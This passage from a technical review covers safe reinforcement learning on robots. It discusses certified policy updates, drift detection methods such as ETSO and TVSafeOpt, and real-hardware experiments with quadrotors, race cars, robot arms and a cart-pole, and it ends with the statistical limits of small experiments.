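In Poisoned Apple, an agent has to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. PPO, EWC and SafeAdapt all completed every trip on the old task safely. However, PPO and EWC would have chosen an unsafe action in 7% of the states where one was possible, while SafeAdapt would have done so in none. Checking only the trips an agent happens to make can therefore miss that it has forgotten how to act safely in other states.

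The algorithm would be much harder to apply to a robot than to these worlds. The largest lake has 64 squares, so the algorithm can list every dangerous state. The state of Coursey and colleagues' two-legged robot has 17 dimensions, and dividing each into only ten values would give 10¹⁷ states. A robot also has momentum, so the rule would have to exclude actions that make a crash unavoidable several steps later. Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving the rule from a safety filter, but someone would first have to build a reliable filter.

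Interval arithmetic is another obstacle because it assumes that all errors in a layer push the result in the same direction. A layer that adds 64 inputs with weights of about 0.1 can widen an interval 6.4 times, and three such layers can widen it about 260 times. The certified box must then be very small, which leaves the robot little room to learn. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025), which describes the framework behind SafeAdapt, notes that these bounds can be very loose even for moderately large networks. Tighter methods need more computation.

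Anisimov and colleagues tested one change of task. To stay safe on many tasks, a robot would have to keep its parameters inside every task's box at once. The region where the boxes overlap might contain no policy that performs well on the next task.

### What drift does to a guarantee

Every guarantee so far describes a particular robot in particular conditions. These can drift, gradually or suddenly, while the policy stays the same.

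| Change | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wear | Braking weakens from 2.5 to 2 m/s² | Stopping from 2 m/s takes 1 m, so a filter that reserves 80 cm allows a crash at about 0.9 m/s |
| Payload | A 40 kg robot carries 20 kg, and its motors limit its braking | Braking weakens by a third, and the stopping distance rises from 80 cm to 1.2 m |
| Friction | Tyres slip on a wet floor | Actions lead to different next states, so engineers cannot reweight trials from the dry floor |
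| Sensors | A distance sensor reads 5 cm too much | The robot passes obstacles 5 cm closer than its filter calculates |

In all four cases, earlier test trials no longer represent the robot's work. Restoring an earlier policy does not solve this, because its certificate also applies only to the robot as it was before the change. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about mechanical faults and changes in friction.

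### Detecting drift

Counting violations is too slow a way to detect a change in risk. If wear raises the risk from 0.1% to 1% per trial, a robot will run about 100 trials on average before its first violation. Prediction errors can reveal the change sooner, because the robot can compare the outcome with its prediction after every trial or even every action.

Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023), in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, do this for SafeOpt, the method that widens a safe set of controller settings. Their version, ETSO, signals a change when a measured performance y differs too much from the model's prediction μ:

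$$|y-\mu|>\beta\sigma+\bar e .$$

Here β and σ have the same meaning as in SafeOpt, and ē allows for measurement noise. After a signal, the robot returns to a backup controller, discards its old data and starts exploring again. On a small real quadrotor, Holzapfel and colleagues showed that ordinary SafeOpt could fail after a change, both while searching and after choosing a controller. ETSO remained safe in these tests.

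The test is least sensitive when the robot explores. Suppose β = 3 and ē = 0.1. At a familiar setting with σ = 0.02, ETSO detects any difference above 0.16. At an unfamiliar setting with σ = 0.2, it misses differences up to 0.7. Slow drift is also hard to detect. If performance falls by 0.01 per trial, at least 16 trials pass before the difference exceeds even the lower threshold of 0.16.

ETSO's safety proof assumes that ETSO detects every change that matters, and that the controller in use when a change happens does not cause an immediate failure. It also requires a backup controller that is safe both before and after the change. The test for changes might miss a faulty sensor, because the robot would use the same wrong readings to control its motion and to measure its performance. Detecting that fault requires an independent measurement, such as a second sensor or a marker at a known distance.

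### When the safe set must shrink or exploration must stop

A robot can also allow for drift before it detects any. TVSafeOpt, from Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, assumes a limit on how much safety can change between one trial and the next. If that limit is L_t, a new setting x′ counts as safe only if some setting x in the previous safe set satisfies

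$$\ell(x)-L\,|x-x'|-L_t\ge 0 ,$$

where ℓ(x) and L are SafeOpt's lower bound and slope limit.

Suppose the lower bound at a steering gain of 1.0 is 0.4, with L = 1 and L_t = 0.05. At first, gains within 0.35 of that setting are safe. If no later trial provides new information, the lower bound and the safe range around the setting both shrink by 0.05 with each trial. After seven more trials only the original gain is still in the safe set, and after eight the set no longer includes that gain either. The robot must therefore keep retesting familiar settings to maintain its safe set. If the set becomes empty, the algorithm stops.

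TVSafeOpt avoids ETSO's main weakness because it does not have to detect changes, but the engineer must know L_t. If the value is too low, the robot may keep using settings that have become unsafe, and if it is too high, the safe set may become empty even though nothing has changed. The method suits gradual wear better than a sudden change such as a new payload, which could exceed any limit that still leaves room to explore. The team tested it on artificial data and simulated gas compressors, not on robots.

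The robot may still be unsafe after the algorithm stops. A drone in flight, for example, still needs a backup controller that works with its present battery, load and propellers. Zhou and colleagues conclude that exploration must pause when no available trial can be shown to be safe. Engineers then have to check the sensors and the backup controller before they test the policy again. This new test needs its own share of δ, just as an update would, even if the policy has not changed.

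## What has happened when robots learned under safety limits on real hardware?

Only a few experiments have let real robots change their own policies under an explicit safety limit. Most used small laboratory machines, such as model cars, quadrotors and a cart that balances a pole. The robots generally improved, and their developers describe the learning as safe, but there were few runs. Robot arms that learn household and factory tasks have mostly relied on human supervisors and gentle motor control rather than an explicit safety limit.

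### Quadrotors that tuned themselves

One of the earliest examples used SafeOpt, the method that widens a safe set of controller settings. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, a quadrotor started with settings that flew safely but performed poorly, and it found better ones without human intervention. SafeOpt's theorem does not cover these flights because the team simplified the confidence bounds.

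The only safety test was a minimum level of performance, which can miss some dangers. A controller that reacts very strongly may follow its path closely on average but overshoot, or demand more than the motors can deliver. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig therefore estimated each safety limit separately from performance, and tested this version on a quadrotor too. Wendl and colleagues point out that such methods can handle only a few parameters and so cannot train a neural-network policy.

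*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* put a reachability filter around an arbitrary learning algorithm and checked the filter's model against new flight data. The filter could then relax where the model had been too cautious and intervene earlier where the data suggested the model was wrong. With this filter, a quadrotor learned to fly without crashing, although the safety analysis treated it as a point mass.

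### Race cars at 60 decisions a second

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on the race car that has to reach a goal behind three tyres. SOOPER lets a new policy drive until a safe baseline policy has to take over to stay within the cost budget. In the first experiment, the baseline came from a simulator based on the car's physics, and the car then continued learning on the real floor. The team repeated this five times. By the end, the average reward was roughly twice the baseline's, and the average cost stayed within budget throughout.

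The reward combines progress towards the goal, a bonus for getting close to it, and penalties for large or abrupt commands, so doubling the reward does not mean the car arrived in half the time.

In a second experiment, the team recorded about ten minutes of real driving with the policy from the simulator. They trained a new, cautious baseline on these 25,000 recorded steps and let SOOPER improve on it, again in five runs. The reward rose and the cost stayed within budget. A baseline can therefore come from recordings, but making them requires a policy that is already safe enough.

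SOOPER's cost is the sum of the car's kinetic energy each time it hits a tyre, plus a penalty for leaving the arena. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so one hit at 2 m/s adds as much as four at 1 m/s. A car can therefore touch the tyres gently and still stay within its budget.

Vignola and colleagues used the same kind of car to test SBSRL, which accepts a policy only if it passes a safety test on each of several learned models. They set the budget at 15, which allowed minor contact with the tyres. Before learning began, they recorded 25,000 steps of real driving with a safe but mediocre policy. The car then learned for 75 trials in each of three runs. It earned more reward than it had with the starting policy and stayed within budget.

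The team also ran a version that tested each policy only on the average of the cost estimates, and it had higher costs during training. Both versions started from the same models and data, so the difference probably came from how they treated uncertainty.

Delays made the task harder than it would be in a typical simulator. The car's position reached the controller late, and commands took time to have an effect. At 2 m/s, a 50-millisecond delay puts the car 10 cm from the position the controller receives. Vignola and colleagues therefore gave the policy a short history of measurements and commands, so its input at each step was 45 numbers instead of nine.

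Gaussian processes were impractical with so many inputs, so the team used the neural-network version of SBSRL, which the SBSRL theorems do not cover. SOOPER's car also used neural networks. The hardware results are therefore evidence about the practical algorithms and would not reveal an error in the assumptions behind the proofs.

Both cars also had help that a working robot might not have. A motion-capture system used cameras placed around the room to measure each car's position. The methods also assume that every trial starts from a suitable position. Vignola and colleagues note that this effectively requires manual resets, which are difficult to arrange in practice. A delivery robot stuck behind a tyre, for example, would have to free itself or call for help.

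### Filters and safety layers on real robots

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, a KUKA robot arm practised air hockey in simulation and then fine-tuned its policy on a real table with ATACOM, the safety layer that turns any proposed action into a motion within the limits. The layer had to keep the mallet on the table and inside its edges, and the joints within their limits. There was little room for error because a mallet that moves slightly too low presses into the table.

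Lu and colleagues tested their adaptive reachability filter on a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled robot common in laboratories, using an approximate model of how the robot moves as prior knowledge. They report that the robot learned safely "with minimal human intervention". That is encouraging for unattended learning, but the amount of intervention is a weak measure of safety, because a robot may need help when it is stuck in a harmless corner, or may scrape along a wall without needing any.

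Cao and colleagues ran AutoSafe in three training runs on a real cart-pole, with limits on the cart's position and the pole's angle. AutoSafe blends in more of a safe controller's action as the robot nears its limits. The team had designed the safe controller from a simplified model, so the machine could balance the pole before it had learned anything.

A Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, ran both the policy and the safety mechanism at 50 decisions a second. A remote workstation trained the policy and periodically sent back new parameters. This arrangement suits a robot that learns while it works because the safe controller keeps running even if the connection fails or an update arrives late.

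The robot makes 50 decisions a second, so its small computer has 20 milliseconds to choose each action. In timing tests on the simulated cart-pole, a barrier filter, which has to solve an optimisation problem before every action, took about 8 milliseconds, while AutoSafe took less than 4. Both would take longer on a slower computer.

The real cart-pole's performance improved over time, and the weight on the safe controller fell. Cao and colleagues describe the learning as safe, but the comparison in which AutoSafe had no violations covers only simulated tasks. The cart-pole is also one of the simplest tasks they tested, with one action and a four-dimensional state. The simulated quadrotor had a twelve-dimensional state and needed the safe controller more often.

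In two experiments from the previous section, Holzapfel and colleagues' quadrotor and Josifovski and colleagues' KUKA arm also learned on real hardware.

### Robots that finished learning in simulation

Many demonstrations of safe robots involve no learning on the robot. Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation with robust safe gradient flow, which restricts each update so that the estimated cost stays within its limit. They then ran the policies on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Crazyflie quadrotor without further training.

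The humanoid learned to walk, crawl and squat. While walking, for example, it had to keep its base at least 67 cm above the ground and limit how far it leaned. To prepare the policies for the real robot, the team varied the friction, pushed the simulated robot and added errors to its joint sensor readings. The Crazyflie drone had to fly to a target that changed every five seconds while obstacles moved around it, some of them straight towards it. On the real drone, the policy avoided the obstacles and stayed inside the arena.

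These trials show that a policy can keep its safe behaviour when it moves from a simulator to a real machine. Every fall and collision during training happened in simulation, so the trials do not measure how safe it is to learn on the real machine.

Researchers can also finish training a safety filter before installing it on the robot. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) trained one to stop a soft silicone limb from bending more than 30 degrees. The limb bends when an electric current heats one of four metal coils. The coils cool only passively, so mistakes are slow to correct.

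The team first trained a simulator on data it collected from random movements. The simulator's predictions were off by about 15 degrees, half the permitted bend. The team then trained the filter in this simulator and ran it on the real limb, which followed a fixed sequence of commands. The filter kept the limb within its limit.

The filter gives each action a safety score and, in theory, can allow any action with a score above 0. The simulator's inaccuracy still forced Sue and colleagues to raise this threshold to 90 on the real limb, a setting they describe as "very conservative". The filter did not keep training on the limb, so it could not learn which of the actions it blocked were harmless.

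### What keeps manipulation robots safe while they learn

Robot arms that learn from their own experience usually depend on simpler protections. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) presented one such system, HIL-SERL, in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. It starts from human demonstrations and then lets the arm practise on the real task. An operator watches and takes control when the arm gets into difficulty, and the algorithm learns from these corrections too.

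HIL-SERL's tasks included precise assembly and work with two arms. The policies reached nearly perfect success rates after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as policies trained by imitation and worked 1.8 times as fast. The operator had to step in less often as training went on.

Part of the protection comes from compliant control, which makes the arm behave like a spring. If the arm is a distance e from its commanded position and the spring has stiffness k, it pushes with a force of about

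$$F=k\,e .$$

For tasks that involve contact, HIL-SERL limits the distance between the arm's target position and its actual position. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 1 cm, for example, the arm pushes with at most about 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, even if the policy sets a target far inside the table.

This limit caps the force of steady pushing but does much less to soften the first impact. A fast arm can still hit hard no matter how soft its spring is, so it also needs a speed limit. The software also confines the gripper to a box around the task, which protects people and equipment outside the box but not a fragile object inside it.

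Like the certified limits on industrial robots, these protections stay in place when the robot updates its policy online. But they run on ordinary research software, which has no certified failure rate, so a bug in the controller could remove them.

Human supervision is less dependable against sudden errors than against repeated mistakes or a slow drift towards danger. If an operator takes half a second to react, an arm moving at 1 m/s travels 50 cm before the operator presses the stop button, while one moving at 0.25 m/s travels about 12 cm. Supervision is also expensive, because although one operator can watch one arm for two hours, a company could hardly afford a full-time operator for every robot in a large fleet.

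Larger models learn in a similar way. A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot motions. *π\*0.6: a VLA That Learns From Experience* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) introduced Recap, a method that improves such a model using demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by people who take over remotely. The robots folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, Recap more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

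Recap collects a batch of experience before it retrains the model, so the policy does not change while the robot is working. Engineers could test each new version between batches, before the robot runs it.

The main results of HIL-SERL and Recap cover success, speed and failure at the task, but they don't include a count of safety violations. A robot can drop a shirt without harming anyone, or bump into someone and still fold the shirt neatly. The success rate that Wang and colleagues reported for their fleet has the same limitation. The number of operator interventions doesn't measure safety violations either, because people also step in when a robot is merely slow or stuck.

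*SafeVLA* (2025) measures safety directly. It trains a vision-language-action model with a cost for unsafe behaviour, as in a CMDP. It reduced the total cost of violations by about 84% compared with the previous best method, and slightly increased the success rate. But the training took place in simulation, so these figures are not measurements of a real robot learning by trial and error.

### What the experiments limited and what they gained

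The table covers experiments in which a policy or controller changed using data from the real robot.

| Robot | What the method limited | How | Gain on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor with SafeOpt | Performance below a set minimum | Confidence bounds on untested settings | Better controller settings |
| Race car, Wendl and colleagues | Average collision energy and departures from the arena | Handover to a safe baseline policy | Roughly double the reward |
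| Race car, Vignola and colleagues | Average collision energy | Safety test on five learned models | More reward than the starting policy |
| KUKA arm with ATACOM | Mallet position and joint limits | Conversion of actions into permitted motions | Policy adapted to the real table |
| TurtleBot 2, Lu and colleagues | Actions that could make failure unavoidable | Adaptive reachability filter | Learning with little human help |
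| Cart-pole, Cao and colleagues | Cart position and pole angle | Blending with a safe controller | Better performance with less help from the safe controller |
| KUKA arm, Josifovski and colleagues | Average safety cost | Cost limit and protection of important parameters | Grasp success up from 20% to 60% |
| Arms with HIL-SERL | Contact force and workspace | Compliant control and human takeovers | Nearly perfect success within 2.5 hours |
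| Arms with Recap | No explicit safety cost | Human corrections | Up to twice the work per hour, or more |

The gains cannot be compared across rows because the tasks and starting policies differ. A method that starts with a poor policy has more room to improve. The safety limits also differ, since some apply to an average and others to every step.

### What can a few runs show?

Small experiments can show a large improvement. Suppose the race car's reward rose in all five of SOOPER's runs. If learning were as likely to lower the reward as to raise it, there would be only a 1 in 32 chance of this happening. Doubling the reward would also be hard to explain as luck because the change is so large.

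Comparing two methods takes more data. Vignola and colleagues ran each version of SBSRL three times. Even if every run of the full version had a lower cost than every run of the simpler one, two equally good versions would produce that result by chance once in 20 experiments. Their simulations make the result more believable, because ignoring model uncertainty led to higher costs there too.

The number of learning runs is far too small to show that accidents are rare. If five independent runs all finish without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of a violation in a run is still 45%. With three such runs, it is 63%. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 runs without a violation.

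Counting trials instead of runs gives a lower risk figure that is easy to misread. SBSRL's three runs had 225 trials in total. If none of them had gone over budget, the average risk per trial would be at most about 1.3%, with 95% confidence. But this averages over all the policies that drove the car, and the last policy matters most. If the final policy in each run had a 50% risk of going over budget and the earlier ones had none, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that every trial stayed within budget.

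SBSRL's limit on average cost is also hard to check because it applies to the expected cost of each policy, and each new policy drove only once before the next update. One drive gives little information about an average. The published graphs show the mean over three runs, which combines three different policies and can hide a high cost in one of them. For example, costs of 5, 8 and 20 have a mean of 11, which is below the budget of 15 even though one drive exceeded it.

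Repeated runs also use the same type of car, the same task and usually the same starting data, so more runs would narrow the bounds only for that set-up.
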